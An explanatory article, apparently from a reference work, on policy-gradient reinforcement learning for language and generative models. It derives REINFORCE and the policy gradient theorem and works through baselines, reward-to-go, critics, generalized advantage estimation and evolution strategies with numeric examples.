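# Policy-gradient reinforcement learning: training language models and generative models from a scalar reward

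## What is a policy, and why can a score not be learned from in the ordinary way?

Policy-gradient methods are reinforcement learning algorithms. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. The system produces a complete output and receives a single numerical score for it from an outside source, and the algorithm then adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The output can be a game of Pong, a robot's movement, a computer program or a picture. Ronald Williams published the basic algorithm, REINFORCE, in 1992, and AI developers now use algorithms derived from it to train chat assistants and reasoning models.

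A score of this kind does not fit the usual way of training a neural network, which needs a correct output to copy.

### Parameters, losses and gradients

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. Training a network means searching for values of θ that make its outputs good. This requires a loss, a function that gives a low number for a good output and a high number for a poor one.

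The gradient of the loss, written $\nabla_\theta L$, is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter alone went up a little. Backpropagation, which is the chain rule of calculus applied layer by layer, computes every entry in one backward pass through the network. Gradient descent then moves each parameter a small step against its entry:

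$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L$$

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Going through the whole dataset before each step would take too long, so stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, takes a step and draws another batch. Each estimate is noisy, but the estimates are right on average, and the loss tends to fall over many small steps. To increase a quantity, one steps along the gradient rather than against it.

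### Probabilities of tokens and of responses

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can write, typically 32,000 to 128,000 according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Given the text so far, the network computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Software then draws a token at random from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The response ends when the draw produces an end-of-sequence token.

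The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write it as

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where x is the prompt, y the response, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens that come before position t. Suppose a model that has just read "What is 2+3?" gives the token "5" a probability of 0.30, and then gives the end token a probability of 0.90. The two-token response "5" has probability 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27. Longer responses are individually very improbable. Five hundred tokens at 0.9 each come to about $10^{-23}$, and for this reason software works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

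$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

An ordinary forward pass through the network computes this sum, which is differentiable with respect to θ, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out. So for any text, good or bad, one can work out which change to the parameters would make the model more likely to write it. This takes little computation, because a single pass gives the probabilities of all the tokens in an existing response, whereas sampling a response takes one pass per token.

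### Training on correct outputs

In supervised training, every input comes with a correct output. The usual loss for language models is cross-entropy, which Welleck (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University, gives as

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here y is the correct output from the dataset. If the correct next token is "5" and the model gives it probability 0.30, that position contributes −log 0.30, or about 1.20, to the loss. At 0.90 it would contribute about 0.11. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's logit, its value just before the softmax, is the token's probability minus one for the correct token, here −0.70, and the token's own probability for every other token. A descent step therefore pushes the logit of "5" up and the others down, with the strongest downward push on the wrong tokens the model had given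 the most probability. Calculating this loss and its slope requires knowing that "5" is the correct token.

In pretraining, the correct token is whatever came next in existing text. In instruction fine-tuning, it comes from example answers. Both are imitation, and Welleck lists three problems with imitation. First, a probable solution may not be correct. Second, the data contain buggy code and abusive comments that nobody wants reproduced, and little of what is wanted, such as written-out reasoning. Third, a model trained only on other people's text gets no practice in dealing with its own mistakes. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, adds that instruction tuning trains a model token by token towards one specific response, while training on whole responses can show it what a better response looks like and which kinds to avoid.

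### A number in place of an answer

For many tasks, judging an output is much easier than producing a good one. A test suite can check whether a program works without containing a working program. A reader can prefer one summary to another without being able to write a better one. A win or loss scores a player's moves in a game without showing which moves would have been better.

In each case, the feedback is a number for a finished output. A program that fails its tests gets 0 without any example of a better program, so there is no target y to use in the cross-entropy formula.

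Backpropagation also cannot maximize the score directly by treating it as a loss with its sign reversed. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) explains that backpropagation is enough only when the loss is a deterministic, differentiable function of the parameters. A test result does not depend on θ in this way, for two reasons. The first is that the output is sampled. Suppose the model gave "5", the correct answer, a probability of 0.30 and the software happened to draw "6". If that probability rises to 0.301 and the random draw stays the same, the output will almost certainly still be "6" and the score still 0. Very occasionally, the output will change to "5" and the score will jump to 1. A function that is flat nearly everywhere and jumps at isolated points has no useful slope. The second reason is that comparing an answer with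 a key, or running code, gives only pass or fail.

Researchers ran into the sampling problem well before reasoning models existed. In a generative adversarial network, one network generates outputs while another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real data. *ReGAN* (2018) applied this to text, using the discriminator's output as the score. The discriminator was differentiable, but the gradient could not reach the generator because the tokens passed between them were sampled. *MaskGAN* (2018) met the same obstacle. A differentiable scorer is therefore not enough when the output is a sequence of discrete choices. *Goal-directed Generation of Discrete Structures with Conditional Generative Models* (2020) faced two obstacles, since it generated discrete sequences, including molecules, and its scoring program had no derivative. More recently, the problem arose in tokenization, where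 the discrete choice is not an answer to be judged. *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to decide where to place the boundaries between tokens. A boundary is either present or absent, so the loss has no derivative with respect to that choice.

Derivatives can, however, pass straight through the sample if the output is continuous and can be written as a differentiable function of the parameters and some random noise, and if the score also changes continuously. Schulman and colleagues call this the pathwise derivative and note that it tends to be less noisy where both approaches are available. Text scored by a pass-or-fail check does not meet these conditions.

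Policy-gradient methods avoid this obstacle by using the slope of the average score rather than the slope of one output's score. The average changes smoothly with θ even though individual scores do not. Suppose the correct responses to "What is 2+3?", in all their wordings, have a combined probability of 0.30, and a correct response earns 1 while any other earns 0. The average score is then 0.30. If a small change in θ raises the combined probability to 0.31, the average score also rises to 0.31.

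### Policy, trajectory, reward and the objective

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each possible situation, or state. In Lambert's example of a thermostat, the state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. At first, the policy switches the heater on and off roughly at random. After many rounds of trial and error, it turns the heater on when the room is cold. The policy can exploit the physics that determines how fast the room warms up, but it can't change that physics.

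A language model is a policy in this sense because its softmax gives a probability for every possible next token. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) therefore uses "model" and "policy" interchangeably. The terms apply to Welleck's arithmetic question as follows.

| Term | Meaning | In the arithmetic example |
|---|---|---|
| State $s_t$ | What the policy has to go on at step t | The question and the tokens written so far |
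| Action $a_t$ | What the policy does next | One token |
| Policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ | The probability of each action in each state | The language model |
| Transition | How the state changes after an action | The new token joins the end of the text |
| Trajectory τ | One complete run from start to finish | The question with a full response, such as "Let's think step by step. 2 + 3 = 5." |
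| Reward R(τ) | The number for the run | 1 if the final answer is 5, otherwise 0 |

A run that ends in "2 + 3 = 5" gets a reward of 1, and one that ends in "2 + 3 = 23" gets 0. The reward arrives only with the last token, so earlier text such as "Let's think step by step" has no reward of its own. It is credited with the final reward whether or not it helped produce the answer.

The probability of a trajectory multiplies together everything that had to happen for it to occur:

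$$p_\theta(\tau) = \rho_0(s_0) \times \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \times \prod_{t} P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The factor $\rho_0$ is the probability of the starting state, here the choice of question, and $P$ is the probability of each transition. Only $\pi_\theta$ depends on the parameters. When a model just writes text, $P$ is always 1, because appending the chosen token involves no chance. If the model browses the web or runs code mid-response, $P$ also describes how the outside software behaves, and usually has no known formula.

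In general a trajectory can collect a reward at every step, and R(τ) is the sum. Textbooks often multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor γ slightly below one, so that early rewards count for more. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 after fifteen steps counts as 0.86. After a thousand tokens it would count as about 0.00004, which would all but erase the verdict on a long response, and work on language models normally sets γ to 1. Authors also differ on what to count as an action. Lambert treats the entire response as a single one, so that each run has just one step; Shen and colleagues and Han and Hu count each token. With one reward at the end and no discounting, both conventions lead to the same goal, which is to make the expected reward as large as possible:

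$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}[R(\tau)] = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)$$

J(θ) is the average reward over the trajectories that the current policy produces. For the single question above it is 0.30, and for a training set the average also covers the questions. The parameters appear in $p_\theta(\tau)$ but not in R(τ), so the reward can be a test suite, a human opinion or any other black box.

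The sum cannot be computed directly, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than $10^{90}$ different responses of just twenty tokens. Training has to estimate the gradient of J(θ) from the few responses that the model samples. The next section explains the short piece of calculus that makes this possible.

### Learning values or adjusting the policy

Policy gradients are one of two broad ways to learn from reward without first building a model of the environment, and the other is to learn values. Q-learning, the standard example of value learning, estimates a function Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The system acts by choosing the action with the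 highest Q. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes this policy as implicit in the values. Policy optimisation instead represents the policy explicitly and changes its parameters to raise the expected reward.

After the text "2 + 3 =", a value-based learner would predict the reward for each candidate token, perhaps 0.98 for "5" and 0.01 for "23", and write the token with the highest prediction. A policy-gradient learner instead gives each token a probability and adjusts those probabilities directly, without needing to predict rewards.

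*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, compares policy-gradient methods with Q-learning. Policy-gradient methods provably converge to a local optimum for many common kinds of policy, whereas Q-learning can diverge when a neural network or other approximation replaces the table of values. Policy-gradient methods also handle continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, where finding the action with the highest Q is itself an optimisation problem. However, their gradient estimates can vary wildly from sample to sample, which slows learning.

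A good reason to adjust a language model's policy directly is that pretraining already provides one, and it is usually rather good. A value-based method would need reliable reward predictions for partly written responses, and Han and Hu note that such values are often hard to estimate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls the direct approach essential for language models because the vocabulary offers tens of thousands of actions at each step. That reason seems weak on its own, since the network computes a number for every token anyway and picking the largest takes almost no extra computation. Actor-critic methods, including the widely used algorithm PPO, combine the two approaches. They adjust a policy directly and train a second network to predict reward, mainly to reduce the noise.

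### Where the method is in use

Robotics and game playing were early uses of policy gradients, and training language models is now a major one. Language models are trained with reinforcement learning after pretraining, using rewards from models of human preference or from automatic checks on answers and code. In the September 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert describes a method in which developers train several specialist models, each with extensive reinforcement learning in its own domain, and then distil them into one. He counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten each behind DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. He also notes that the most complex models are released without full details of their training, so the public record over-represents developers who publish.

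Shen and colleagues describe a further extension to agents, where a trajectory is a long session with tools and outside feedback. They exclude two methods from the family because each replaces J(θ) with a different objective: direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, and distillation in its original form, where a student model learns to match a teacher.

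## How does a single score become a gradient?

A brute-force way to estimate the gradient of the average reward, J(θ), is to change one parameter slightly, sample many responses, measure how much the average reward changes, then restore the parameter and repeat with the next. Baxter and Bartlett (2011), in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, call this the crude Monte Carlo technique and consider it far too inefficient for most problems. A model with a billion parameters would need a billion batches of responses for one step. Policy-gradient methods instead estimate every entry of the gradient from the same few responses, or even from one.

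### The derivation

The starting point is the objective as a sum over all possible trajectories:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)$$

Differentiate both sides. The reward R(τ) does not contain θ, so the derivative acts only on the probability:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau)$$

The sum still runs over every possible response, and we can't yet estimate it by sampling because, as Shen and colleagues point out, it is no longer an average over what the policy produces. An average weights each term by its probability, but here the weight is the slope of a probability, which can be negative.

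The log-derivative identity repairs this. By the chain rule, the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the thing inside divided by the thing itself:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = \frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau)}{p_\theta(\tau)} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau) = p_\theta(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$$

Substituting the right-hand side into the sum brings the probability back as a weight:

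$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

Now the gradient is an ordinary average, and one can estimate it as one estimates any average. Run the policy N times, multiply each run's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and take the mean:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\tau_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau_i)$$

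This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average for any N, and it approaches the true gradient as N grows. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, explain that unbiasedness makes it possible to guarantee that stochastic gradient steps converge. It does not limit how far a single estimate may be from the true gradient.

The gradient of log p(τ) is the gradient of p(τ) divided by p(τ), and this division corrects for how often each response is sampled. In a hundred samples, a response with probability 0.01 appears about once, and one with probability 0.5 about fifty times. If each appearance led to an equal update, the common response would gain more just from being common. Dividing by the probability multiplies the rare response's update by 100 and the common one's by 2, so over many samples the difference in frequency cancels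 out.

The derivation assumes that the samples come from the current policy, because the average is taken over that policy's distribution. It also assumes that the reward does not depend directly on θ. If it does, the formula needs an extra term for the gradient of the reward, as Baxter and Bartlett note.

### Why the learner needs no model of the world

The formula asks for the gradient of the log-probability of a whole trajectory, and that includes the environment's transition probabilities, which are usually unknown. They drop out once the logarithm has turned the product into a sum:

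$$\log p_\theta(\tau) = \log \rho_0(s_0) + \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \sum_t \log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Only the policy's terms contain θ, so the gradients of the others are zero:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The training software needs the final reward and the model's own token probabilities, which a forward pass supplies. The environment helps determine which trajectories occur and what rewards they receive, but it affects the gradient through the samples, so nobody has to write a formula for it or differentiate it.

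In the same formula, R(τ) multiplies the whole sum over steps, so one reward at the end of a trajectory is enough to weight every action in it. But every action gets the same weight, whether or not it helped. Good steps in a failed response get proper credit only over many samples, because they appear more often in responses that succeed.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and the only parameters are their logits, all equal to 0. The softmax gives each response a probability of 1/3. The software samples B, which earns a reward of 1.

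The gradient of log π(B) with respect to the logits is one minus the probability for B, and minus the probability for each of the others:

$$\nabla \log \pi(B) = \left(-\tfrac{1}{3},\; \tfrac{2}{3},\; -\tfrac{1}{3}\right)$$

Multiplying the gradient by the reward of 1 leaves it unchanged, and a step of size 1 makes its entries the new logits. Their exponentials are about 0.717, 1.948 and 0.717, which sum to 3.381. B's probability is now 1.948/3.381, or about 0.58, and A and C have fallen to about 0.21 each. A and C fell because the three probabilities have to sum to one, not because the calculation compared them with B.

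We can check that the estimate is right on average in this example. Suppose B gets a reward of 1 and the other two responses get 0. A third of the time the software samples B and gets the gradient above. Otherwise the reward is 0 and so is the update. The average is therefore (−1/9, 2/9, −1/9). Differentiating J directly gives the same result. J is the probability of B in this case, so the derivative of the softmax is 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 for B's own logit and −1/3 × 1/3 = −1/9 for each of the others.

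In general, B's entry is p(1 − p), where p is B's probability. At p = 0.001, the average gradient is about 0.001, and 999 samples in a thousand change nothing. So a model that almost never succeeds learns very slowly from its successes, even when they are valuable.

Now suppose A also has a reward of 1. Sampling B still pushes A down, even though A is equally good. The average update is the same for A and B, at 1/9 each, and −2/9 for C. In an actual run, though, the samples come one after another. An early B makes the next B more likely, and nothing afterwards restores A and B to equal probabilities.

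### Where the estimator came from

Baxter and Bartlett trace the estimator to work by Aleksandrov, Sysoyev and Shemeneva in 1968 and Rubinstein in 1969. Statisticians call the ratio ∇p/p the likelihood ratio or the score function, though this "score" has nothing to do with the reward. In the 1980s and 1990s Glynn, and separately Reiman and Weiss, extended the method from independent draws to processes that unfold step by step. Researchers in other fields also needed gradients of averages, for problems that didn't involve learning agents. Mohamed and colleagues list the pricing of financial derivatives, supply chains and the control of traffic lights.

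Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, arrived at the method independently and brought it to neural networks. He considered networks whose units produce random outputs. After each trial the environment broadcasts one number, r, to every unit, and each weight w changes by

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\frac{\partial \log g}{\partial w}$$

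where g is the probability the unit had given to the output it produced, α is the learning rate and b is a baseline, which reduces noise. The name REINFORCE is an acronym for the terms of this rule: "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The eligibility is the derivative of the log-probability.

Williams proved that the average update points in a direction that increases the expected reward, and that if all weights share one learning rate, the average update is proportional to the gradient of the expected reward. A second theorem covers episodes in which one reward arrives after many steps, as when a language model's answer gets one grade. The algorithm only has to keep a running total of each weight's eligibilities and multiply it by the reward at the end.

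He acknowledged that the theorems describe the average direction of a step and do not show where a long run of steps ends up. Earlier researchers had shown that in the simplest case, with two actions and rewards of 0 or 1, the algorithm always settles on a single action but may settle on the worse one. He also reported that the version for episodes was especially slow in simulations because, he thought, it spread credit or blame evenly over all past steps.

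Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, a paper from the 1999 NIPS conference, put the gradient in a form that refers to states and actions instead of whole trajectories. This is the policy gradient theorem:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Here $d^\pi(s)$ measures how often the policy visits state $s$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the current policy. Q-learning's Q instead assumes the best possible actions afterwards. In the arithmetic example, once the model has written "2 + 3 =", the token "5" has a Q near 1 and "23" has a Q near 0, so a step along the theorem's gradient shifts probability from "23" to "5".

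Surprisingly, the formula contains no derivative of $d^\pi$, even though changing θ also changes which states the policy visits. The proof starts from the value of the first state and unrolls it one step at a time. The effect of reaching different states later is already included in the Q of the earlier action that led to them.

Replacing the unknown Q in the theorem with the reward a run actually earned gives REINFORCE. Sutton and colleagues remark that Williams's theory can be read as implying their result, and they credit Marbach and Tsitsiklis (1998) with the first version for average reward per step. They added a proof that a learned estimate of Q can replace the true one if it meets certain conditions, and that the resulting algorithm converges to a local optimum. They thought such an estimate was probably essential for fast learning, and noted that REINFORCE, which doesn't use one,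 had attracted little attention. Lambert describes several language-model projects that have since returned to REINFORCE-style algorithms, partly because dropping the separate value network saves memory.

### The model's own output as the label

The update also has a reading that requires almost no probability theory. Take the cross-entropy loss of supervised training, put the model's own sampled response where the correct response would go, and multiply by the reward:

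$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

If we treat the sampled responses $y_i$ and their rewards $R_i$ as fixed, a descent step on this loss is exactly an ascent step along the estimate $\hat g$. Each sampled response serves as a pseudo-label. A reward of 1 trains the model on the response as if it were a correct answer from a dataset, a reward of 0.5 has half the effect, and a negative reward pushes its probability down.

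The best-known statement of this view is Karpathy's (2016) essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, about a program that learns to play the video game Pong from screen pixels. A small network with one hidden layer takes the change between two frames as input and outputs a probability of moving the paddle up. The program samples a move from that probability and records it as a "fake label". It can't yet determine whether the label was good, so it waits for the result.

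In Karpathy's example, the network plays a batch of 100 games of 200 frames each and wins 12. The update encourages all 2,400 moves from the games it won and discourages all 17,600 from the games it lost. Many moves get the wrong label. A perfect return at frame 50, for example, counts as a mistake if the paddle misses the ball at frame 150. But a good return makes winning a little more likely, so over thousands of games the updates favor good returns over bad ones. After three nights of training on a laptop, with roughly 200,000 games and 800 updates, Karpathy's network was slightly better than the game's built-in opponent. Needing that much practice for a task with two possible moves gives some idea of how little information each result carries.

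Williams's paper already contains the same interpretation in algebraic form. For a unit that outputs 0 or 1 and has no baseline, his rule multiplies the reward by y − p, the unit's actual output minus its probability of outputting 1. Supervised learning uses the same factor, but with the correct output in place of the unit's own.

For language models, this makes the software simple. The core of the code Lambert prints is three lines long. The first line adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each response, leaving out the prompt. The second multiplies each total by the response's advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline, then averages over the batch and flips the sign. The third runs backpropagation. Apart from the sampling and scoring, a developer can reuse supervised fine-tuning code almost unchanged.

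### Rewards of 0 and 1

With a pass-or-fail check and no baseline, the connection with supervised training is exact. Every failed response has a weight of 0 and drops out of the sum. If K of the N responses pass, the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{K}{N} \times \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i:\, R_i = 1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The part after the multiplication sign is the gradient from ordinary supervised training on only the successes. The factor K/N only changes the length of the step. When two responses out of eight pass, REINFORCE takes a quarter of the supervised step on those two. Williams mentions that the older literature on learning automata called this kind of rule "reward-inaction". The name fits because only successes change the parameters. If every response in the batch fails, the gradient is exactly zero.

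The equivalence depends on keeping all the successes. An easy prompt that the model solves 90% of the time contributes nine times as many successes as a hard one that it solves 10% of the time. Developers sometimes keep the same number of successes for every prompt so that easy prompts don't dominate the training data. This is reasonable, but it optimizes a different objective. The gradient of log π, averaged over the successes for one prompt, equals the gradient of the log of the success rate on that prompt. Training on equal numbers per prompt therefore raises the average log success rate, so going from 1% to 2% on one prompt counts as much as going from 40% to 80% on another.

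The match also holds only for the first step, because the gradients are equal only at the parameters that produced the responses. After the update, those responses come from a slightly outdated model. REINFORCE would discard them and sample again, while fine-tuning for several passes over the filtered set trains the model to imitate a fixed collection of texts. How long old samples remain usable is a separate problem.

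### Where the comparison with supervised training fails

A supervised dataset stays fixed during training. If half its examples are A and half are B, cross-entropy pulls the model towards a probability of 0.5 for each and keeps it there, because any drift towards A makes the B examples pull harder. In policy-gradient training, the model generates its own samples, so the data change as the model does. When A and B earn the same reward, a model that drifts towards A samples A more often, and the additional updates towards A exactly offset the stronger pull of each B. The average update is zero, so early random drift can persist and even carry the model all the way to producing only A or only B.

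Unlike in ordinary imitation, the weights can be negative. If B had received −1 in the three-response example, the same step would have cut its probability to about 0.16 and raised A and C to about 0.42 each, even though neither was sampled or scored. The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a loss with negative weights has no lower bound, unlike a supervised loss, which cannot go below zero.

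Finally, the loss does not measure progress, which can mislead anyone used to judging training by its loss curve. Suppose exactly one response is correct and earns a reward of 1, and the model gives it probability p. The loss averaged over the model's own samples is then −p log p.

| Probability of the correct response | Average reward | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
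| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

As a model goes from never succeeding to always succeeding, the loss starts at 0, rises for the first third of the way, and then falls back to 0. The formula is designed to produce the right gradient at the current parameters, and its value means little. The average reward is the quantity to watch, preferably on prompts outside the training set, along with some check that the reward still reflects what one wanted.

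### Differentiable rewards and evolution strategies

REINFORCE uses only the value of the reward at the sampled output. When the reward is differentiable with respect to that output, REINFORCE ignores a lot of information that the pathwise derivative uses. Williams described a case in which y comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Writing y = μ + σz, where z is standard normal noise, allows backpropagation from the reward through y to μ and σ.

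REINFORCE can give a much noisier gradient estimate than the pathwise method. Suppose y is drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ = 0 and standard deviation σ = 1, and the reward is −(y − 2)², which is highest at y = 2. The true slope of the average reward with respect to μ is 4. The pathwise method takes the slope of the reward at each sampled y, and these slopes average 4 with a standard deviation of 2. REINFORCE multiplies each reward by (y − μ)/σ². The results also average 4, but their standard deviation is about 9.3, so without a baseline REINFORCE would need around 22 times as many samples to be equally accurate.

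If the reward has a trustworthy gradient, it is usually better to use it, and some developers of image generators pass gradients back from a learned reward model. REINFORCE works without modification for rewards that have no gradient, such as the result of a unit test.

Evolution strategies go further and treat the model as a black box too. They add random noise to the weights, run the altered model, and move the weights towards the alterations that scored well. If ε is a list of independent standard normal numbers, one per weight, and σ sets the size of the noise, the estimate rests on

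$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[R(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[R(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\, \varepsilon\big]$$

where R(θ + σε) is the reward that the altered model earns. This is the log-derivative identity once more. Williams's rule for a normally distributed output multiplies the reward by (y − μ)/σ², and if the "output" y is the whole list of weights, centred on θ, that factor becomes ε/σ. In effect the choice of weights is the action, and there is one such action per run.

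This method needs no backward pass, which saves memory. The model can also pick its most probable token every time, because the randomness the method needs is in the weights. A run of ten thousand tokens therefore involves one random draw of the weights instead of ten thousand random tokens. The method maximizes the average reward in a neighbourhood of θ rather than the reward at θ itself, but the difference is minor for small σ.

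The weakness of evolution strategies is that they don't use backpropagation, which calculates exactly how each weight affects the probability of each token. REINFORCE does use it, so it only has to estimate which tokens contributed to the reward. Evolution strategies have to estimate by trial which changes to the weights contributed, and in the worst case the noise grows with the number of weights, which can be in the billions. That worst case assumes that the reward responds to every direction in weight space. If only a few directions matter for a task, as may well be true when fine-tuning a pretrained model, the method can do much better than the number of weights suggests.

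## Why is the gradient noisy, and what reduces the noise?

REINFORCE's gradient estimate is unbiased but noisy, so a single step can go in the wrong direction, and successive steps partly cancel out. The developer has to either lower the learning rate, which slows training, or use more samples per step, which takes more compute. Much of what later algorithms add to REINFORCE reduces this noise.

### Where the noise comes from

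The gradient is noisy partly because a batch holds only a few of the enormous number of possible responses to each prompt, and a different draw would have given a different gradient. Lambert adds that pass-or-fail rewards make this worse, because results of 0 and 1 are further apart than closely clustered scores. Taking more samples reduces the noise, but halving it requires four times as many.

The other source of noise is that the total reward weights every step. Suppose a run has 100 steps, and each step gives a reward of +1 or −1 that depends only on the action at that step. If the policy acts at random, the total has a standard deviation of 10. REINFORCE multiplies the gradient for step 1 by that total, although 99 of the 100 rewards have nothing to do with step 1. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*,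 give this as the reason the noise grows with the length of the run. Working out which actions produced a delayed result is called the credit assignment problem.

### Subtracting a baseline

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, each with probability 0.5, and A earns 10 while B earns 11. Raising A's logit should lower the average reward, because A is the worse response. The exact slope is (10 − 11) × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25.

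A single sample never gives REINFORCE the true gradient of −0.25. When it samples A, the gradient of log π(A) with respect to A's logit is 0.5, so the estimate is 10 × 0.5 = 5. When it samples B, the gradient of log π(B) with respect to A's logit is −0.5, so the estimate is 11 × (−0.5) = −5.5. These estimates average to −0.25, but half of the time the update increases A's logit, even though A is the worse response, and the estimate is 20 times as large as the true gradient. It would take 441 samples to reduce the standard error to 0.25, the magnitude of the true gradient.

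Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from both rewards changes A's reward to −0.5 and B's to 0.5. A's estimate is then −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25, and B's is 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25, so both samples give the exact gradient. In real problems, a baseline reduces the noise without removing it.

Subtracting the baseline is safe because it contributes nothing to the average. For any number b that does not depend on the action,

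$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = b \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)} = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Subtracting a baseline b from the reward doesn't change the expected gradient. The probabilities always sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero, and multiplying them all by the same b still gives zero. The baseline may depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens, but not on the token being scored. If b were each response's own reward, for example, every update would be zero.

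The proof holds for any baseline b, but not every baseline reduces the noise. In the example, a baseline of 21 would leave the gradient exactly as noisy as having no baseline. The usual choice is the expected reward, and the actual reward minus the expected reward estimates the advantage. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, and correct responses earn 1 and incorrect ones 0, a correct response has an advantage of 0.7 and an incorrect one −0.3. The update now lowers the probability of incorrect responses, which had no effect on it without a baseline because their reward was 0.

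### Reward-to-go and the critic

Rewards that arrived before an action are already fixed when the policy acts, so they behave like a baseline. Shen and colleagues use the same proof to show that dropping them leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Each action's weight is then the reward-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. In the hundred-step example, this cuts the average number of rewards in a weight from 100 to about 50. It doesn't change the weights for a language model whose only reward comes with the last token.

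A better baseline takes account of how the run is going. The value V(s) is the expected reward-to-go from state s, and the advantage compares it with the expected reward-to-go after a particular action:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

According to Schulman and colleagues, weighting each action by its true advantage gives almost the lowest noise possible. The true advantage is unknown, so an actor-critic method estimates it using a second network, the critic, which learns to predict V(s). The critic is trained by ordinary regression, adjusting its prediction for each state in a sampled run towards the reward-to-go that followed.

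With predictions for every state, we can judge a step by how much it changed the prediction. This is the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If the critic is exact, δ equals the action's advantage on average. It also excludes the randomness of later steps, so it is much less noisy than a full run's reward. But errors in the critic bias δ, and more samples do not correct that bias. Schulman and colleagues consider such bias worse than noise, because training can settle on a poor policy however much data it gets.

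Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) is a compromise between trusting the critic and waiting for the result. It adds up the temporal-difference errors from the current step on, with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ per step:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Setting λ = 0 keeps only the current error. Setting λ = 1 cancels the intermediate predictions, leaving the actual reward-to-go minus V(s).

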